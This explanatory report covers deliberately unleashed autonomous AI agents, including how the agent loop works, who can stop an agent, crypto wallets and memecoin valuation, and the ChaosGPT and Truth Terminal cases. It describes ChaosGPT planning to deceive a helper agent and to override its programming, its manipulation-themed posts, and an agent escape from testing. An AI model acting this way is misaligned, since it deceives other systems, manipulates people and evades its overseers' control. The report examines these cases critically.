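# Deliberately unleashed and long-running autonomous AI agents, 2023–2026

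## What an autonomous AI agent is and who can stop one

Since 2023, people have set AI programs running in public with broad goals and little supervision, as stunts, art, businesses and experiments. In an early stunt that year, an anonymous operator gave ChaosGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity. By February 2026, the developer Sigil had published Automaton, open-source software for an agent meant to pay for the computer it runs on, under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

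In this report, an autonomous agent is a program that calls a language model (software that produces text in reply to text) in a loop, carries out the action selected by the model's output, and feeds back the result. The operator is the person or group that starts the agent and holds its accounts, keys or server. Usage varies considerably between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used commercial agents, does not settle on a definition. It instead looks for systems that work with little human oversight, pursue high-level objectives such as "make money", can change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. It also notes that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no intention, and this report uses them in the same way.

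### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running machines, gives the example of a user asking a model to send an email. The model writes a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the email account acts on that request.

The program and the model work together in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agent frameworks (the software around the model) work in much the same way. The program first assembles a prompt containing the goal, some standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the program can run, such as a web search or a post to a social media account. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If the reply is a request,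 the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back, so that the next reply can take the result into account. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a documentation page for developers, follows one small task through the loop. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of code, but doesn't pick any of the commands. On the first turn, the model requests the command that runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it requests the contents of the file and of its tests. On the third, it requests an edit and another run of the tests, and all of them pass. The fourth reply contains only a short text report of the repair, and the loop ends.

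Unlike that task, "make money" has no natural end, so whoever sets up the agent has to set the limits. Anthropic's software doesn't cap the number of turns or the spending unless the developer sets a limit. The developer also decides which tool calls run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the software blocks. When a call is refused, the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. These settings account for much of the difference between an assistant and an autonomous agent, and someone can change them in a minute.

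Bolin writes that the model service need not keep anything between calls, because Codex resends the conversation history each time. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when it nears the limit. Agents that run for weeks usually need storage outside the prompt as well. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that the agents of spring 2023 used Pinecone, a database that served as a kind of memory for earlier replies and documents. OpenClaw, a later framework, saves state as the last stage of every run, according to its *Agent loop* documentation.

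What persists over a long run is therefore mostly the records the program keeps, and the operator can change the model that uses them. Codex can send its requests to any compatible service. Switching to another company's model may lose some of the earlier reasoning, because Codex stores it in an encrypted form that OpenAI's servers decrypt and the new model presumably couldn't read.

### Released, supervised or escaped

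Autonomy comes in degrees. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale on which the human's role ranges from directing the work, through approving particular actions, to only observing. A deliberately unleashed agent is near the observing end. Its operator runs it in public on purpose and approves few or none of its individual actions. In a supervised run, an organisation also leaves an agent running for days or months, but its staff watch the agent, can step in, and have usually chosen its accounts and environment in advance. The distinction is blurry in practice, because an operator who advertises an agent as autonomous may still be reading drafts and deciding which ones go out.

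This report covers deliberate releases and supervised runs of AI agents. In both, someone decided to let the agent act, so it is reasonable to ask what that person could see and how they could still stop it. An escape from a company's test differs because nobody intended the agent to reach the outside world. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke out and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

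### Who can stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agentic system, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that halting it at any one of them does not stop everything. Five parties control a small agent on a rented server.

| Party | What it controls | What can continue after it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The program, its instructions and saved files, and usually its passwords and keys | Copies that other people run |
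| Model provider | Access to the model | The program itself, with tool calls already issued; the operator may connect another model |
| Server host | The machine on which the program runs | A saved copy, if someone starts it elsewhere |
| Account platform, such as a social network or email service | The account through which the agent posts or writes | Activity through other accounts and channels |
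| Payment service, such as a bank, card processor or currency exchange | Ordinary payments, and conversion between cryptocurrency and ordinary money | Direct payments in cryptocurrency |

One company may fill several of these roles, and an operator who runs an open model on a home computer has no outside model provider or host. Normally, only the operator controls the whole agent, so an ordinary agent is easy to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that shutting down the process or revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use a service) is enough. Those in the other four roles can act without the operator's consent, but each can affect only the part of the agent's activity that runs through its own service.

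The table leaves out governments because they mostly have to work through one of the five it lists. Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. None of them covers the servers on which an agent runs.

The power to stop an agent does little good if nobody uses it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He kept 1,213 of them, and in roughly 80% of those no one stopped the system. That figure is not an estimate for autonomous agents, because the database also covers deepfakes, biased risk scores and vehicles, and stops were more common where the system was more autonomous. The power to stop an agent can also end up with the wrong person. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent followed a stranger's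 instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The stranger had simply changed a display name to match the owner's.

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done. Its messages, orders, payments and changes to records remain, including those in the operator's own systems.

### Closed APIs, open weights and hosted inference

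A model provider's control over an agent depends on how the agent reaches its model. With a closed API (application programming interface), a company offers paid remote access to a model but keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and can end that access. The first popular agents worked this way. Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023, and BabyAGI, by the venture investor Yohei Nakajima, sent their prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4. Kahn noted that every call cost the user money. An agent in a continuous loop could run up a large bill. Another investor, Nathan Benaich, told Kahn that free, open models might one day replace GPT-4.

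At the end of 2025, nearly all of the 30 large commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Their sample leaves out small and experimental projects almost by design, so it cannot establish which models the operators of unleashed agents used.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for download and cannot recall them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Many people lack that hardware and pay for hosted inference, which means running a model, open or closed, on someone else's servers. An agent that uses an open-weight model this way still stops getting replies if the hosting company closes the account. The same happens if the operator loads the weights onto a rented server and the rental company closes that account.

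If a host cuts off an open-weight agent, its operator can move the weights to another host or a machine at home, restore the saved files and carry on with an identical model. An operator who loses access to a closed API has to find another way to reach that company's model or switch to a different one, which may behave differently. Some software can make the switch automatically. Nous Research's Hermes agent framework, for example, can move to another provider or model when the first one fails. A claim that an agent depended on a particular company therefore needs evidence of who served the model and whether the operator had a substitute ready, as well as the model's name.

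### Wallets, memecoins and market capitalisation

Many unleashed agents have had money attached to them, nearly always cryptocurrency. A pair of cryptographic keys, called a wallet, controls the cryptocurrency. The public key works like an account number and the private key signs payments, so whoever holds the private key can spend the money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the features that matter for agents. A person or program can open an account and transfer funds without the registration or identification a bank would require, and payments are irreversible.

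Qu and colleagues add that the protocols behind these currencies provide no way to disable a wallet. A wallet lets a program pay without asking a human each time, but it does not stop the operator from shutting down the model or the server, and an agent whose only server is gone cannot spend its money. Allen and colleagues list the idea that an agent with a wallet is independent among the field's common misconceptions. Qu and colleagues reserve the term self-sovereign agent for one that could pay for, move and adapt itself without continuing human help, and they know of none that fully does so.

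Wallets also make it hard to tell who made a payment. The public ledger proves that somebody used the private key, but if the operator has a copy, it cannot show whether the payment came from the model's output or from a person. The operator probably has a copy unless the key is kept in sealed hardware designed to hide it from the machine's owner.

Most agents with wallets have relied on a single source of income, typically issuing memecoins, according to Qu and colleagues. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency token based on a joke or trend. Its holders have no claim on anybody's earnings, so its price depends on what the next buyer will pay. Reports about memecoins usually quote the market capitalisation, which is the last price times the number of tokens in existence. This figure can be very different from the amount of money people have made or lost.

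Suppose there are one billion tokens, which trade through an automated pool holding 20 million tokens and $2 million. A common type of pool sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. The price is $2 million divided by 20 million, or 10 cents, so the market capitalisation is $100 million. A holder then sells 100 million tokens, worth $10 million on paper, into the pool. The pool now holds 120 million tokens and, to keep the product the same, about $333,000, so the seller receives about $1.67 million before fees. The price falls to just under 0.3 cents and the market capitalisation to about $2.8 million.

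So a trade that moved less than $2 million has wiped out some $97 million of capitalisation. Without new buyers, all the holders together could never have taken out more than the $2 million in the pool. Capitalisation exaggerates gains as well as losses. In the same pool, purchases of about $586,000 raise the price from 5 cents to 10 and add $50 million to the capitalisation. A person's actual gain is what they received on selling, less what they paid, and only records of actual trades can show that.

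### Three questions for every case

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms run "Know Your Agent" checks on the agents they deal with to establish, among other things, who operates the agent, what it may do, and who can pause it or revoke its access. Similar questions apply to past cases, with more attention to what the surviving evidence supports.

The operator of an autonomous agent always makes some of the choices, such as its goal, tools, model or start time. A person may also have written the prompts, picked the best of several outputs, approved each post or restarted the program when it stalled. A log of model outputs and tool calls can show much of what the agent chose and what a person chose. An operator's later description is weaker evidence, especially if the operator profits from the agent's reputation for independence.

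An agent's effects are the changes it makes in the world, such as a post that strangers read, a payment, a deleted file or an attack on a named person's reputation. They count whether or not anyone intended them. A plan to buy a weapon or hire a lawyer is not an effect if the model only prints it and no program acts on it. Other people's reactions can have larger effects than the agent's own actions, as when traders bid up a token because of something it posted.

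To judge which of the five parties could have stopped the agent, we need to know whether each had a working way to stop it at the time and knew enough to use it, and how quickly the operator could have restarted the agent elsewhere.

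## ChaosGPT, 2023: what the recorded runs show

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT. An anonymous person told it to destroy humanity and recorded it as it ran. The video went up on YouTube on 5 April 2023, six days after Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. Almost everything known about the run comes from that video and posts on ChaosGPT's Twitter account.

### Auto-GPT and continuous mode

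The user gave Auto-GPT a name, a role and up to five goals, and it then ran the agent loop on its own. It could search the web, read and write files, run code and start other agents to help with subtasks. Richards intended it for business. *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a LessWrong post, quotes an early description saying that the program "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". BabyAGI, the other popular agent program of that spring, used a similar loop to work through a list of tasks that the model extended and reordered.

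By default, Auto-GPT needed a person's approval to act. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* (2023), the user guide from Richards's company, explains that after each action the user typed "y" to authorise the next command, "y" and a number to authorise several, or "n" to quit. Adding one word to the command that started the program switched on continuous mode, which removed these pauses. The guide advised against using it because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The user could still end the run at any time by pressing Ctrl+C.

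A long run also increased the operator's OpenAI bill. For GPT-4, OpenAI charged at least 3 cents per thousand tokens of input (about 750 words) and 6 cents per thousand of output. A step that sent the model 4,000 tokens and got 500 back would have cost about 15 cents, and 300 such steps about $45. The guide told users to set a spending limit with OpenAI.

### The run of 5 April

The video begins with a notice that continuous mode is on, followed by the warning. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) lists the five goals that came next: wiping out humanity, dominating the world, spreading chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and becoming immortal. Each goal had a line of explanation. The third, for example, said that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction for its own amusement". According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT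 is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent was also assigned the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user then confirmed the start, and the loop began.

Auto-GPT displayed the model's replies under the headings "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism". Futurism transcribed the first reply. Under "thoughts", the agent wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans, and under "reasoning", that this information would help it work out how to reach its goals. Its plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results and write an article about them, and then design strategies for using such weapons in the long term. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need other GPT agents to help. Writing an article suits market research, which many people were asking Auto-GPT to do, better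 than it suits the goal of destroying humanity.

The search found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and the model's output identified it as the most destructive weapon ever detonated. ChaosGPT then generated the idea of tweeting about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons", according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023).

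ChaosGPT later started a helper agent that ran on GPT-3.5 and asked it for more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main agent then wrote out a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. This also failed, and the main agent went back to searching Google by itself.

The press accounts of the run describe no other resistance, and this refusal presumably came from OpenAI's safety training of GPT-3.5. The main agent also ran on an OpenAI model, yet it had gone along with much worse goals. One likely reason is that the operator had cast it as a villain, and its first steps, such as a web search, were harmless in themselves. The helper was asked to research deadly weapons, which is much closer to what safety training teaches a model to refuse.

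With no bomb within reach, ChaosGPT's output turned to gaining power and then to manipulating people. The Decoder notes that the plan was to do this legally. It involved telling people on Twitter that humanity was destructive and selfish, which was meant to stir their emotions and win them over. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, preserves the two posts from that morning in its *ChaosGPT* entry. The first, at 9:21, called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" The second, at 9:36, called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to help eliminate them.

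A follow-up on 12 April was again about manipulation and gaining followers. Fox News quoted a similar post from the account, which called the masses "easily swayed" and said people without conviction were the easiest to manipulate.

### Its reach and its end

When Vice reported on the run, a day or two after the video appeared, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

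The audience grew quickly after that. Within about a week, according to Know Your Meme, the tweet about the bomb had 34,000 views and the one about human beings had nearly 112,000, with 422 likes. The video had passed 119,000 views. On 9 April the account was replying to people who had written to it, assuring one that its programming was flawless and promising another a reward under its rule. ChaosGPT had planned to gain followers, but the audience probably came mostly because news sites had written about an AI with orders to destroy humanity. None of these sources names anyone whom ChaosGPT harmed.

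Twitter apparently banned the account. The evidence is a remark in *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, by a participant who thought the project was an obvious joke. The participant gave neither a date nor Twitter's reason. A ban would have taken away the agent's audience but would not have stopped the program.

ChaosGPT probably did not run for long. One participant in the *ChaosGPT* thread doubted that it was still running, because anyone could start Auto-GPT on a laptop and it stopped when the laptop was off. No report mentions OpenAI closing the operator's account, and later works that cite ChaosGPT describe only what it did in April 2023. The operator most likely lost interest.

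### Which model it used

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder describes the set-up as a modified Auto-GPT running GPT-3.5. A participant in the forum thread wrote that ChaosGPT used mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the helper agents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also treats the model as GPT-4.

Auto-GPT could use both models, which would explain the disagreement. By mid-April, its guide described GPT-4 as the main model and GPT-3.5 as the one that summarised files, with a GPT-3.5-only setting for people without access to GPT-4. The helper that refused was certainly a GPT-3.5 agent, according to both Vice and Futurism. GPT-3.5 is perhaps the better guess for the main agent too, because The Decoder was describing this particular set-up, while the others may have assumed Auto-GPT's usual one. But nobody has published a log that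 would show which model the main agent used.

Which of the two models the agent used makes no difference to the question of control, because both were closed. Know Your Meme reports that the video's description identified the software as a modified Auto-GPT using the official OpenAI API. The operator therefore needed a paid OpenAI account, and OpenAI could have ended the run by closing that account. One commenter on LessWrong made the same point about Auto-GPT agents in general.

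### What the video can prove

The video is good evidence that an OpenAI model, run in a loop and given a villain's role, would produce plans of this kind and issue commands to pursue them. Someone could have faked the text on the screen, but there was little reason to, since Auto-GPT was free and anyone with a paid OpenAI account could have run it with the same five goals.

The recording is much weaker evidence of how independent the agent was. An anonymous operator made it, chose which run to publish and edited it down to about 25 minutes. Viewers can't tell how many earlier runs accomplished nothing, what the cuts left out, or whether the operator restarted the program when it got stuck. The word "modified" is also vague, and could mean anything from an extra tool to a rewritten prompt. By mid-April Auto-GPT was saving an activity log to a folder, and viewers could have answered most of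 these questions from a complete log.

Outsiders saw ChaosGPT's public tweets, so the tweets certainly existed, but it is unclear how they were posted. Futurism lists the agent's tools as web browsing, reading and writing files, communicating with other GPT agents and running code, with no separate tool for posting to Twitter. The agent may have posted by running code, the operator may have added a posting tool, or the operator may have copied the text into Twitter by hand. If the operator posted by hand, the model still wrote the tweets, but a person approved each one, and continuous mode was supposed to remove that approval step.

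The text under the on-screen headings "Thoughts" and "reasoning" should also be read with caution. The model generated it because the program prompted it for text of that kind. It shows what the agent proposed to do next, but may not accurately describe how the model arrived at that proposal.

Some later descriptions claim more than the recording shows. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the project bypassed the model's safety filters, and *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of safety research, repeats the claim. The press accounts describe only one attempt to get around a safeguard, the one on the helper agent, and it failed. Giving the main agent a villain's role may count as a bypass in a loose sense, since the model might well have refused the same goals in an ordinary chat. However, these accounts show no sign of any technical trick, or of the model giving out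 information that a search engine would not.

### A joke or a warning

Most people who discussed ChaosGPT at the time found it funny. People in the forum thread called it clickbait and compared it to a character from the cartoon *South Park*. One suggested that it made all the classic villain's mistakes because so much of the writing about taking over the world is about film and cartoon villains. Another said it was more like a troll than a hacker. A user of Auto-GPT's chat server protested that it was not funny, but Vice's reporter disagreed.

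Others took it more seriously, although they did not think the agent itself was dangerous. Futurism worried mostly about the human motives behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues call ChaosGPT "merely a warning", because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They are concerned about people who might release a more capable successor, including those who want to cause harm, those who believe that AI should replace humanity, and those who come to think that AIs deserve freedom. Safety researchers had long argued that an AI pursuing a goal would have reason to stop people from switching it off. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy said that Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT supported a simpler argument, that people will not keep an off switch in the first place.

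The two views are compatible, since one is about what the agent did and the other is about what people will do. The record is clear enough that the run was harmless, but how people will behave is harder to judge from a single stunt. ChaosGPT shows that a week was long enough for somebody to give a new agent the worst goals they could think of, turn off the approvals and put the result online. The same person might not have done so with an agent they believed could succeed, since the joke depended on the agent being hopeless, and the operator probably knew that it was.

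The case supports the claim that people will give destructive goals to agents they believe to be harmless, but not the broader claim that somebody will give such goals to any agent, however capable. Sooner or later one of these people may be wrong about an agent being harmless, which is a concern because one careless operator is enough and nobody has to approve the experiment. Many AI theorists had worried about a different problem, in which a system causes a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing an innocent goal. ChaosGPT's operator chose its goals, so the run is not evidence about whether an AI would arrive at such goals by itself.

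Some people concerned about AI safety welcomed such experiments. One commenter on LessWrong thought that showing how easily someone could build an agent that tries to destroy humanity might greatly increase public concern. Another quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was glad to see people working hard on GPT-4 agents because he wanted whatever could go wrong to go wrong early, while the damage would be relatively limited.

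That argument was persuasive in April 2023 because the agents were so poor. Auto-GPT often lost track of what it had already done and repeated the same subtask endlessly, and its errors accumulated because it worked from its own earlier output. The models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. ChaosGPT's failure is therefore very weak evidence of what would happen if an agent built on one of these models were given the same five goals.

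## Truth Terminal: its operator's account and the market record

Truth Terminal is a language model whose posts have appeared on X since June 2024. Its operator is Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand. According to Know Your Meme, he described the project in October 2024 as "a study in memetic contagion", meaning how catchy ideas spread between people. Ayrey has talked at length about how his bot works, whereas ChaosGPT's operator stayed anonymous and left little beyond an edited video. There is also a public market record, because a stranger named a memecoin after one of the bot's posts and traders pushed the coin's market capitalisation past $1 billion.

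### From the Infinite Backrooms to a fine-tuned Llama

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talking to each other and put the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms. The online magazine Pirate Wires, which profiled him a year later, reports that he had primed one copy with talk of consciousness and self-awareness, while the other imitated a computer. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that he told the models to explore their dreams, gave them the keystroke Ctrl+C as a "safeword", and promised to step in if things became dangerous, though he never stepped in. He also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely words more often, so the conversations drifted into nonsense sooner. The reconstruction originally said that Ayrey had retrained Claude, but a correction says he only gave it long, strange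 prompts.

The site accumulated about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in roughly a third of them, the models ended up discussing ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one they made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph that internet users had been tricking one another into opening since the 1990s. Ayrey thought the idea would spread. *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, a timeline by the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks, records that he and Claude published a mock-academic paper about it on 20 April.

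Ayrey then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, by training it further on a small collection of text. Accounts of that text differ. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself, trained on his own chats with Claude Opus, but that a coding error filled the data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request. The reconstruction lists about 500 Backrooms conversations and the goatse paper. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the researcher Zarinah Agnew, Ayrey put the total at perhaps 500 megabytes. The last two figures are hard to reconcile, because 500 megabytes of plain text is roughly 80 million words, and 500 conversations would have to average about 160,000 words each, the length of a long novel.

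On any of these accounts, the training text contained goatse, so it is unsurprising that the bot wrote about it. The reconstruction nevertheless treats the bot as an example of a "sleeper agent", a model whose hidden behaviour appears only after a trigger. Its evidence is that the bot posted for almost three weeks without mentioning goatse, began to mention the message board 4chan on 5 July, and first used the word "goatse" on 8 July, in reply to a question about "deep shitposts". Three weeks of posts from one account cannot establish a trigger. That would require running the model many times with and without the supposed trigger and comparing the results. A person was also choosing which outputs to publish, and a change in that person's taste would produce the same pattern.

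The reconstruction names Llama 3.1 as the bot's model, but Meta released that version on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post on 17 June. The bot must have started on an older model, most likely Llama 3, which came out in April, and Ayrey may have moved it to Llama 3.1 later. Pirate Wires puts the launch in July, but the reconstruction links to individual posts from June, and Blockworks gives the same starting date.

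Truth Terminal ran on Llama, but Know Your Meme names the model as Claude 3, probably because Claude produced the Backrooms conversations. Anthropic could have ended the Backrooms by closing Ayrey's account, but neither Anthropic nor Meta could have ended Truth Terminal, because it ran on downloaded weights. A server host, if Ayrey used one, could only have interrupted it.

### How Ayrey chose the posts

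The software around the model runs an ordinary agent loop, imitating a text terminal with a command for posting. In one example reproduced in the reconstruction, the model outputs the command "twitter post" followed by an account of a dream about being stuck in a loop. The prompt above it includes a warning that the model sometimes gets stuck on one train of thought and an instruction to always return to Twitter.

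However, Ayrey approved what the model published. The model read its feed and proposed several continuations, and he selected one. He told Agnew that he selected "branches", generated more text from the promising ones and worked towards whatever was new.

Choosing among continuations gives the operator a great deal of influence even if the model writes every word. Four options at each of five steps allow 1,024 possible sequences. Or suppose that only one reply in twenty would praise a particular coin. An operator who looks at one reply will probably see no praise, but one who looks at twenty has a 64% chance of finding at least one that praises the coin. If the operator published that reply, it would be genuine model output but weak evidence of what the model usually produces.

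Much of the coverage did not mention that Ayrey approved the bot's posts. The reconstruction has the bot posting "autonomously", and a second newsletter, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, called its endorsement of the coin an "apparently independent choice". Within days, Blockworks' own timeline and a user of X both pointed out Ayrey's role. The user's proposed correction, dated 20 October and preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), describes the bot as semi-autonomous and its posts as "curated and posted by its human creator".

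Ayrey's statements are not entirely consistent. Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*, an October 2024 article for the Daily Dot, reports that Ayrey said he had the account's log-ins but did not post to it, and that he had deleted only two posts, both containing the goatse image. He had also said that he was monitoring the bot in real time. He may have meant that he never posted words of his own. Filtering posts before publication may also explain why he deleted so few, since in 2025 he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

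Ayrey's admissions that he steered the bot deserve more trust than his denials. The bot's fame and the value of the coins in its wallet depended partly on people believing that it acted alone, so he had a reason to play down his role and no obvious reason to invent one. Only a complete log, including the continuations he rejected, would show how much he steered. A later experiment used sealed hardware to try to remove the operator's influence entirely.

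### Andreessen's bitcoin

The first money came from the venture investor Marc Andreessen. In early July 2024, Ayrey posted the model's answer to a question about what it would do with $5 million. Andreessen replied by calling for the bot to be freed, and he and the bot's account began to negotiate in public. Asked whether a grant would be enough, the bot's account listed a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator.

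Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen, since hundreds of people were competing for its attention. But that crowd came later. The account had about 8,500 followers at the time of the grant, compared with about 113,000 when Blockworks wrote in October. Nor is a nudge needed to explain why the bot replied to a famous investor who had just addressed it by name. Ayrey did, however, choose to let the replies through.

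According to Ettinger, Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, worth about $50,000. Whoever controlled the receiving wallet then moved most of it through a series of other wallets. The blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger, shows the amount and the movements, but not who held the keys or what the money paid for. Ettinger saw no sign of how the bot interacted with the wallet, if it did. In October, Ayrey was still only planning to let the model see its balance.

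*Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, a sceptical article from Protos, another cryptocurrency news site, concludes that Andreessen had simply given money to a man, and that both knew it and played along with the joke. The article is surely right about who could spend the money.

### An anonymous coin and a prompted endorsement

Since July, the bot's output had mentioned launching a cryptocurrency. The idea appeared in its reply to Andreessen, and a later Backrooms conversation listed a token launch to raise $5 million among the bot's goals, along with planting forests and writing fart jokes. According to Ayrey, neither he nor the bot launched the coin that made the bot famous.

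On 10 October 2024 the account posted about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus". Someone then created a coin of that name (ticker GOAT) on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a memecoin in a few clicks. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*, a price-tracking page, identifies the creator only by a username, @EZX7c1. The ledger can show which wallet created the coin but not who owned the wallet, so it cannot confirm or refute Ayrey's denial.

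According to the reconstruction, a cryptocurrency enthusiast linked the coin to Truth Terminal 66 minutes after the post about the species. About two hours later, Ayrey publicly asked the bot whether it endorsed the coin and whether it would buy any. Twelve minutes later, the bot's account replied that it endorsed the coin.

Ayrey both asked the question and approved the answer. He has said that he sampled the model's answer repeatedly before approving the endorsement, which was a sensible precaution. If nearly all the answers were favourable, the post represented the model's normal response to that prompt. However, the question was leading, the model had been trained on goatse, and the coin was named after the model's own joke.

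The reconstruction draws a much stronger conclusion, that the episode shows AI can successfully manipulate markets. The post did move the price, as Ettinger also reports. But manipulation usually implies a plan, and people took the steps that turned a joke into a market. A stranger issued the coin, another promoted it, Ayrey asked for an endorsement, and traders bought in the hope that others would follow. The reconstruction's second example is a coin called Russell, which rose 30% within hours of an endorsement on 21 October. Memecoins often move that much without a bot's help, so the example adds little evidence of manipulation.

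### What the coin and the wallet were worth

GOAT has a supply of almost exactly one billion tokens. CoinMarketCap's price page, *Goatseus Maximus*, records a low of $0.0000195 on 10 October 2024, equivalent to a market capitalisation of about $19,500. Protos reported that the market capitalisation had passed $150 million by the following Monday, four days later, and $225 million by Tuesday. The price peaked on 17 November at $1.36 a token, for a market capitalisation of roughly $1.36 billion. CoinGecko lists a peak price of $1.35, and Pirate Wires gives a peak market capitalisation of $1.3 billion. Rounding and averaging prices across different exchanges could explain these small differences.

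GOAT lost almost all of its value after the peak. MarketBeat's *Goatseus Maximus Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (GOAT)* shows a capitalisation of $78.8 million on 4 September 2025. More than a year after the peak, CoinMarketCap listed it at $18.9 million, and CoinGecko has since shown about $14.1 million, with the price 99% below its peak. These figures overstate what holders could get by selling, since CoinMarketCap put the money available in trading pools at 7.64% of the capitalisation, or about $1.4 million.

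Many people confused the coin's value with the bot's wealth. A widely shared post on X said that Andreessen had sent the bot money to help it "escape into the wild" and that it had spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. At about the same time, a critic on X put the bot's wallet at $300,000 and said the money was memecoins that people had sent for free, not trading profits from Andreessen's grant. Ettinger found just under $500,000 in the wallet a day or so later.

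Later accounts give higher figures. Agnew's introduction values the bot's tokens at more than $1 million, and Pirate Wires calls it a multi-millionaire. These figures are compatible, since the price of GOAT rose about fivefold between Ettinger's article and the peak. Blockworks estimated in October that Ayrey's wallet and the bot's together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it gifts. Those three million tokens were worth $1.35 million at the time and about $4 million at the peak. People also sent the bot other coins. One of them, Fartcoin, which took its name from the bot's posts, reached a capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025, so the wallet may have reached its highest value after GOAT peaked.

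All of these figures are paper values. An analyst could use the ledger to work out what Ayrey or anyone acting for the bot received through known wallets, but would have to follow each sale and could easily miss a wallet that nobody had linked to Ayrey. Blockworks' reassuring finding that the ten largest holders had only 10.1% of the coins is uncertain for a similar reason, since one person can hold many wallets and an exchange can keep thousands of customers' coins in a single wallet.

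### Who lost money

The money that early holders took out of GOAT came from later buyers. An investment of $1,000 at GOAT's peak would have been worth about $10 at CoinGecko's later price. The same amount invested at 45 cents, the price when Blockworks published its timeline, would have been worth about $31. But $10 invested at the first day's lowest price would still have been worth about $7,000 after the crash.

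The total loss is much harder to establish. Most holders paid far less than the peak price, so it was not $1.3 billion. CoinMarketCap counts about 75,900 holders, but that number excludes everyone who sold all their coins at a loss and includes some early buyers who profited. An exact figure would require matching every buyer's purchases and sales. The blockchain holds only part of that information, because exchanges such as OKX and Bybit keep their customers' trades in their own books. Much of the later trading was also in futures, which are bets on the price. According to CoinGecko, daily futures volume was 28 times the volume in the coin itself.

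The extent of Ayrey's responsibility for these losses is debatable. He did not create the coin, his known share was small, and most buyers knew what a memecoin was. But he approved posts promoting a coin that he and the bot held, and some of the audience thought an AI had picked it. Protos argued that the account's supposed independence did not relieve him of the ordinary legal duties that came with owning the bot, such as honesty in advertising and care in promoting anything that counted as a security.

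A clearer case of harm came at the end of October 2024, when hackers took over Ayrey's own X account. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, attributes the break-in to a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number and then receives the victim's login codes. The hackers promoted a fake coin named after the Infinite Backrooms. Its capitalisation reached $25 million before falling 98%, and the hackers took about $600,000.

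The hack worked because buyers trusted a particular person's account and a phone company gave that person's phone number to the attacker. It did not depend on any weakness in the AI, although Thuo presents it as a lesson about the security of AI-driven accounts.

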